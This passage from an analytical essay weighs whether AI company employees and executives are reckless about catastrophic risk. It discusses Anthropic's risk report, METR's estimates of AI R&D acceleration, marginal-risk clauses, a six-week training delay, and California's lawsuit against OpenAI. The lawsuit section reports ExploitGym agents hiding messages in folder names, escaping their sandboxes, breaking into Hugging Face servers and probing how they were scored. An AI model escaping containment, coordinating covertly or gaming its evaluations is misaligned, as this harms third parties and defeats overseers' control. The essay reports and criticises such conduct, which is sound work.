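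Newport also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure. He thinks the dangerous systems are a narrow class of AI agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out. The ones that worry him have hacking tools and few safety checks, and run for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop developing them and lose almost no revenue. If he is right about the revenue, the companies are taking an avoidable risk, as a charge of recklessness requires.

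However, Newport doesn't believe that such agents can become superintelligent and threaten human existence. Recklessness requires both a real risk and awareness of it. If extinction is as implausible as he thinks, the companies can still be reckless about hacking and other smaller disasters, but his headline about killing billions of people isn't justified.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and critics suspected Hubinger's post was a calculated attempt to make the company's products sound powerful. Others thought the large companies wanted regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) answered that the outlet's reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened.

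The charge is weak against Coxon. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their price.

The software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke defended the researchers' sincerity on other grounds. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, he points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers about AI destroying humanity by 2008, long before anyone could make money from the idea. Goedecke isn't convinced by the argument himself, but he thinks that people who have spelled out their beliefs for two decades deserve to be taken at their word.

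Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also considers Coxon sincere. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal beforehand, and Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to spread his posts, but regards this as normal practice and not a conspiracy. But Lambert rejects the extinction estimates. He thinks that people at the AI companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, and that they underestimate how much human bottlenecks will slow down AI that improves itself. This objection to Hubinger's number is more serious than the charge of marketing, because a sincere person can still be badly wrong.

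Critics can't use Hubinger's figure to accuse him of both marketing and recklessness. The first accusation assumes he made the figure up to impress investors, while the second assumes he believed it and so knew of the danger. A company may still profit from its employees' sincere fears, so a reader who believes Hubinger can remain suspicious of how Anthropic uses those fears.

The size of the audience doesn't help settle the matter either. Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier that year. He also cites research by Timur Kuran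 and Cass Sunstein on how a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones.

### Whether a believer would quit

Wilkins asked why researchers who believe their company's products could wipe out humanity don't "spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". He aimed the question at Christiano, but many people asked it about Hubinger.

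This argument doesn't show that the researchers are lying. Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI could kill everyone, yet one resigned and the other stayed. That choice depends on what each expects to happen after he leaves, which the 10 percent figure doesn't measure. Goedecke lists the usual reasons for staying: nobody can destroy every data centre in the world, many researchers think a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, and some expect the first superintelligence to stop all rival projects, so that there are "no draws in the AI race".

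These reasons explain why a sincere person might stay, but they don't show that staying is right. The last is especially uncomfortable. A researcher who wants her company to build the first superintelligence so that it can shut down everyone else's is proposing to take control of the world's future. She should also expect her competitors to hurry when they hear of this plan.

Stanciuc concludes that the dispute exposes "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone sees the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. This fairly describes how the employees see their situation, but Christiano's remarks suggest that the companies have more freedom than this. In September he wrote that leading developers "have a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", for example by slowing down where necessary or sharing evidence about risk. In November he said that if everyone at OpenAI and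 Anthropic agreed on a pause, it would be reasonably likely to happen.

The charge fits Christiano poorly. He doesn't train models, and he has publicly called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. According to an agreement quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, his committee can halt the release of a model. One commenter there called Christiano's role defensible, despite thinking that any technical work for OpenAI was unethical because the company would use it to make AI more capable. Another had resigned from the AI safety centre Constellation over his move, and argued that AI companies had already captured too much of the safety movement.

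Both commenters have a point. A seat on a safety committee may reduce the risk considerably, but only if its members use their power. And much of the danger may arise while a company trains a model and uses it internally, before there is a release to halt. Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it would be reasonable to judge his decision the same way.

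### No specific wrongdoing

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company, so he wasn't blowing the whistle on them. Forlini credited Coxon, however, with giving up his shares and making it easier for others to speak.

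The critics are right that Coxon exposed no hidden misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Joe Benton, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", which confirms the general picture but adds no incident.

Still, a charge of recklessness doesn't require evidence of secret conduct, and the conduct Coxon objects to is public. Two companies are trying to build self-improving AI, and the head of alignment science at one of them says the company has no plan for keeping the result under control. Readers can disagree over whether the effort is justified, and Coxon's posts contain little that would persuade someone who thinks it is.

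Others have supplied some of the detail Forlini wanted, with claims about conduct that, unlike a percentage, someone can investigate. Lambert points out that OpenAI took weeks to notice some of its agents' hacking. Christiano said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. The day after Coxon resigned, the BBC cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI safety institute.

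### Alignment researchers, model trainers and executives

Distinguishing own-work risk from field risk lowers the figure far more for an individual employee than for a company. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 percent and three companies shared nine tenths of it equally, each would have an own-work risk of 3 percent, or about 1 in 33, which is only about a third of the field's risk. Anthropic had some 5,600 employees in July, so an equal share of its 3 percent would be about 1 in 190,000 per person, more than 18,000 times smaller than the field's risk. However, dividing the risk among employees would not reduce the company's 3 percent.

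Hubinger's figure was for the total risk from AI, not the risk added by his own work on alignment. That work is meant to lower the total, and may well do so. But in the plan Marks describes, alignment research is what allows a company to move on to the next, more capable model. If Hubinger's results mainly persuade Anthropic that it can safely go faster, he could be adding to the danger. Bengio makes a similar objection when he urges safety researchers to leave. Still, calling Hubinger reckless is unfair on this evidence, because nothing in his posts shows that he ignores this possibility, and he isn't giving Anthropic false reassurance when he tells the public that it has no plan.

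Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, has a harder case to make, because that work makes AI more capable, which is how Hubinger expects the danger to arise. If they share his estimate, they are knowingly contributing to the risk. Their main defence is that someone else would do the job, which is less convincing the more skilled they are. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that he used to wish "big training wins" were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. A person can feel this way and carry on, but they need a reason that holds up against the question Coxon put to former colleagues, whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

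Executives have the least protection from criticism. They decide what the company trains and how fast, so all the risk from the company's own work is relevant to them, and if Marks is right that senior people are the most worried, they can't plead ignorance. They can still argue that rivals would do the work instead, but unlike a researcher, they can contact those rivals and propose terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer to investigate their models' unauthorised actions. On August 28, a month after its chief scientist signed a letter asking for ways to slow down, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

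## Anthropic's risk report and its six-week training delay

The percentages from Amodei, Hubinger and Christiano all describe the danger from AI as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on August 14, a few weeks before Hubinger published his percentage, assesses the danger from the company's own models. The 186-page report covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, including Model 2, an internal system it has no plans to release. It comes close to estimating own-work risk, the chance that one company's work causes a catastrophe.

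### What Anthropic assessed

Anthropic considered three ways its models could cause a catastrophe. A model doing important work, for example inside Anthropic itself, might pursue aims nobody intended. Models might automate research and development so far that people lost control of its pace. They might also help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report in February. It also rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for security specialists, notes that Anthropic was less confident about this second rating than before, because its models had become so good at the test tasks that the results no longer showed much about their limits.

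The report's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and it expects little harm from the faults it knows about. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed faults that affect their behaviour in every situation. Faults that appear only in certain situations are harder to find, so Anthropic relies more on monitoring and other safeguards, which it thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe from such faults. It thinks those safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work against a hidden fault that affected behaviour in every situation.

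Much therefore depends on the claim that hidden, pervasive faults are very unlikely, which Anthropic supports with four weaker claims. Two of these are that its experience with earlier models makes such faults "unlikely", and that its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong makes them "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognised when it was being tested, and behaved well only then, could undermine more than one of Anthropic's reasons, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis. Fouchier's safeguards against infection also shared a weakness.

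The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* picks out a different part of the report as the most serious. Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Unlike Hubinger's percentage, this is evidence about Anthropic's own conduct. But the company hadn't noticed the gap, so in the Model Penal Code's terms the lapse looks like negligence at worst.

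| | Hubinger's figure | Anthropic's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI? | Everyone's | Anthropic's |
| Which systems? | Any that exist within the next decade | Those that existed by July 15, 2026 |
| What harm? | All humans die | A catastrophe by one of three routes |
| How likely? | More than 10% | "Low" |

Taken together, the rows don't show Anthropic telling the public one thing and its employees another, though the last row alone might suggest it. Hubinger himself called the risk from existing models low. But "low" is less informative than a percentage, and repeated low risks can add up. Suppose it means half a percent, and that Anthropic publishes two reports a year for ten years, each covering new models with the same independent risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe from this one company would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent. The risk is unlikely to stay constant, because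 nearly everyone in this debate expects later models to be more dangerous.

Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be worth much, but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that Anthropic revealed alarming facts it had no obligation to disclose, and that he was somewhat reassured, provided the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't easily check for such omissions, so the reviews by METR, the independent evaluator that Benton joined, matter a good deal.

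### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had already reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown it. The company had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

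METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it replaced the researchers. A large speed-up might be dangerous by itself, because people would have less time to notice faults in one generation of models before the next arrived.

Anthropic's safety policy now has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power or other resources.

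Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the company was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

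The public sentence may have been true, but it was misleading, because a reader told that something has not yet doubled could imagine an increase of 30 percent as easily as one of 97 percent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

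METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day, November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

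The main measurement uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests.

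METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, and if the contributions add up, AI raised the rate of progress to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. That is less than a doubling, so Anthropic's cautious wording was defensible. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about how much of a doubling AI must cause for it to count as "due to AI".

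METR's data come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that progress on messier real work could be different. He still considers the result significant, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend is much harder to see from public models alone. One sudden jump could explain the scores of released models, but the scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

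Readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If publishing a research method would speed up every rival, keeping it secret could lower the total risk, even though it makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what to remove, so its explanation would be more convincing if a public body could see the full version.

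A rating of how dangerous Anthropic's models are doesn't measure how the company's speed affects the rest of the field. Even if all its models were harmless, its progress could frighten competitors into cutting their own safety tests, and a catastrophe might then come through another company. The risk from Anthropic's own work, narrowly defined, would be zero, but its marginal effect on the total risk could still be large.

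### "Marginal risk" in safety policies

In AI companies' safety policies, "marginal risk" means the danger a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that explains how to break into a hospital's computers, a second model with the same ability adds little risk.

The big companies have written this reasoning into their rules in different ways. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to loosen its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

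Anthropic put a similar provision in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards in such a case because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company wrote that some precautions have much less value unless the whole industry takes them, and that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on what others did. All of these rules can be revised, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

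The argument for such clauses is that a precaution should protect someone. If a careful company withholds a model while a careless one offers an equivalent to everybody, attackers can still use the equivalent, and ordinary users lose the safer product. A policy that ignored rivals could also put careful companies out of business without reducing the risk.

The objection is that each company compares its release with the existing danger, which includes everything other companies have already released. Suppose that AI carries a 1 percent risk of some disaster, and that four companies each promise never to release a model that adds more than half a percentage point. If each company releases three models that add exactly that much, the total rises to 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7 percent without anyone breaking the promise, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

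OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer helps only a little. If every other company keeps its safeguards just slightly stronger than the worst company's, safeguards across the industry will still be nearly as weak as the worst. Anthropic's old promise to acknowledge the total risk was more useful, because a regulator who knows the total can set a limit on it, which no company can do by looking only at the risk it adds.

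The choice of baseline can also change how much harm is attributed to a single model. In a September 2026 report on criminals and other attackers who used its models, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm they caused "with AI versus without AI", so the baseline is a world with no AI at all. A hacker who does ten times as much damage with Claude as without any AI has received a large uplift, but Claude's marginal effect was close to zero if he could have switched to a competitor's model within the hour. Uplift is the fairer measure of what a company's product did, and it doesn't shrink when rivals behave badly, but the marginal effect is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company withdrew the product.

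### Six weeks that become two or three days

Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that leaving AI unbuilt would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic's critics also used the word "reckless", and Amodei applied it to pace, so by his standard it matters how much his own company slows down.

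On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

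The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much smaller estimate. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The group's model simulates how AI takes over a growing share of AI research and so speeds up the creation of its successors. A user can add a restriction and see how much later certain milestones arrive. For the training delay, the forecasters assumed that pretraining stopped for six weeks while other research continued. This assumption explains most of the result, because Anthropic's researchers can still use their existing models to find better algorithms and apply them when pretraining resumes in January.

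A simplified calculation, which is much cruder than the group's model, shows how six weeks can shrink so far. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster than it is with the current one. Getting that model 42 days late then costs

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would cost 42 days. The result therefore depends on how much better the next model is than the one already in use.

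Lifland compares the delay with another measure in Amodei's essay, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve future models. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would experiment with 14. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate how long such a period would delay superintelligence.

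| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's columns) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week training delay because it applies again to every new model. Lifland assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, and he stresses that each of his figures is the median of a wide range. The mathematician Olle Häggström was still unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September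 essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85.

### What the estimate leaves out

The forecast is a rare attempt to quantify the effect of one company's decision, but it measures time, not the probability of catastrophe. Converting time into probability requires an assumption about how much each day of delay lowers the risk. If a year's delay lowered it by 3 percentage points, and every day contributed equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.02 points. With eight billion people alive, that is still 1.6 million lives saved in expectation. A few days can matter a lot if the danger is as great as these people think, though it would take about 146 such delays to add up to a year.

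The number of days also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. Better security could keep a dangerous model away from thieves who would take no precautions with it, and better alignment could make the January model safer whenever it arrived. Either could easily be worth more than the delay itself.

The biggest omission is probably the reaction of rivals. If Anthropic's example had a 1 percent chance of leading to an agreement that held everyone back for a year, that chance alone would add 3.65 days of expected delay, more than the whole direct effect. There is some reason to hope for a response. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay by the evening it came out. But agreeing with an essay costs a company much less than leaving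 its computers idle.

Rivals could also respond by speeding up. If another company is about to reach the same capabilities first, Anthropic's delay won't postpone their arrival and may give the lead to a less careful developer. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be outrageous, and somebody inside would probably expose it. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow its progress more than the training delay does.

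### Why a small delay doesn't mean a small contribution

The forecast that six weeks without pretraining postpones the danger by only two or three days compares two versions of Anthropic that both carry on with their research. METR found that this research was advancing at about twice its former speed, and the effect of the delay is small largely because the work that continues is so productive. The forecast therefore doesn't show that Anthropic makes little difference to the danger, as a defender of the company might claim. Nor can the figure be scaled up to conclude that closing the company for a year would delay the danger by only about three weeks.

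A delay now can't undo the effects of earlier work either. Even if Anthropic's success since its founding has already brought superintelligence a year closer by drawing money and competitors into the field, the six-week delay would still postpone dangerous capabilities by the same two or three days. Anthropic's earlier work could also have made the world safer on the whole, through its safety research and its influence on rivals.

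Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist", meaning that Anthropic's marginal effect on risk can be negative. He says this could happen through a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that the companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

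Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both. Mowshowitz believes the leading companies' safety standards are still inadequate. If he is right, spreading them may not make up for the extra speed. Amodei gives examples of the benefit but doesn't estimate the harm from the extra speed, so his essay doesn't show which is larger.

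The people who produced the smallest number in this dispute don't use it to excuse anyone. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the kind of advance condition missing from Carlsmith's essay, though in stating it Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

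### The warning to investors

Anthropic also had to describe its risks to potential investors. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in its stock filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

Unlike Hubinger's percentage, this statement concerns Anthropic's own work. But it is about speed, and contains no probability of catastrophe or estimate of how the world would fare without the company. A newspaper that reported it as an admission of a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would be adding a number from a different source about a different group.

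Still, the filing may be more useful to a critic than Hubinger's post. A company can be liable for misleading investors, so it has good reason to choose its words carefully. Anthropic had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Less than three months later, it told investors that it might be about to reach a danger sign it had defined itself, so it can no longer plausibly say that it was unaware of its part in the acceleration.

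## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: an accusation based on conduct

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in that its AI agents carried out in July. He accuses the company of testing dangerous systems carelessly and misleading the public about its precautions. A judge could decide the case without forming an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

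### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its products have in order to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models.

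The agents could install software from a shared store called Artifactory. From July 8, agents stuck on their tasks used it to leave one another messages hidden in folder names and to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then found exposed passwords and access keys for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

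METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI accepts the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

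METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

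Neither report suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted this to happen. The charge against the company has to be carelessness.

### Warnings before the attack

METR did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's handling of them. The most damaging evidence on that subject comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
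| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
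| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that this is hindsight. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. That finding helps explain the attack, but it came from a review afterwards, so it wasn't a warning that OpenAI ignored in June.

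### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two state laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers or interferes with the community at large.

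The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. It says that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, failed to monitor the agents properly and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could find new flaws and might behave destructively to finish a task, and because agents had shown signs of escaping for weeks. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

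The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity itself on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. In both versions, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also asking for money to be returned to those who lost it and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a very small sum for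 OpenAI, if the court counted eighty losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards. On November 22 Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

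### Negligence or recklessness

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape. Missing the signs may have been negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, while ignoring them would have been reckless because the company knew of the risk. Bonta doesn't have to choose between the two, because neither of the laws he relies on requires recklessness. Florida's attorney general was more explicit in a June suit about the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence among the claims, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "reckless and willful" conduct.

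A well-known test of negligence comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who used it in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose another week of checks before restarting the tests on July 7 would have cost OpenAI $1 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 20 percent to 5 percent. If a break-in does $20 million of damage, the checks would have prevented 0.15 × $20 million = $3 million of expected harm, more than their cost, so skipping them would have been negligent. These numbers are invented, but engineers and accountants can estimate numbers like them. The calculation uses the marginal effect of one precaution, 15 percentage points, and doesn't use p(doom).

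OpenAI can't use the replacement argument here either. If it had kept its agents contained that week, no rival's agents would have broken into Hugging Face in their place.

OpenAI has better defences. It says it has to test models without some safeguards to learn what they can do. That is a respectable reason to disable the filters that make a model refuse to hack, but a poor reason for weak monitoring, because stronger monitoring wouldn't have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI itself says that the automatic review used in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The company can also argue that nobody knew about the flaw the agents used on July 8. But negligence usually depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and agents had already escaped in May.

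Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. That is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most other tugs didn't have them. A company's own promises can also be a stricter standard than common practice. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several safety experts said that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed a risk level in its published policy.

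The case for negligence looks strong on the dates OpenAI itself gave. Recklessness is harder to prove because knowledge was spread around the company, and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July were not the people who saw the escapes in May. But those leaders did know their testing infrastructure had been compromised, and tests resumed two days later. Whether that was reckless depends largely on whether they honestly believed the repairs were enough.

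### Executives' words as evidence

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups brought a different kind of case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They sought to freeze models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with recent incidents but relies heavily on executives' statements, including Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate.

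| | Advocacy groups' suit | California's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accused? | Five companies together | OpenAI |
| Of doing what? | Developing AI that they can't control | Testing agents without adequate containment or monitoring |
| What was the warning? | Executives' statements and recent incidents | Escapes in the weeks before the attack |
| What should they have done? | Stopped | Secured and supervised the tests |

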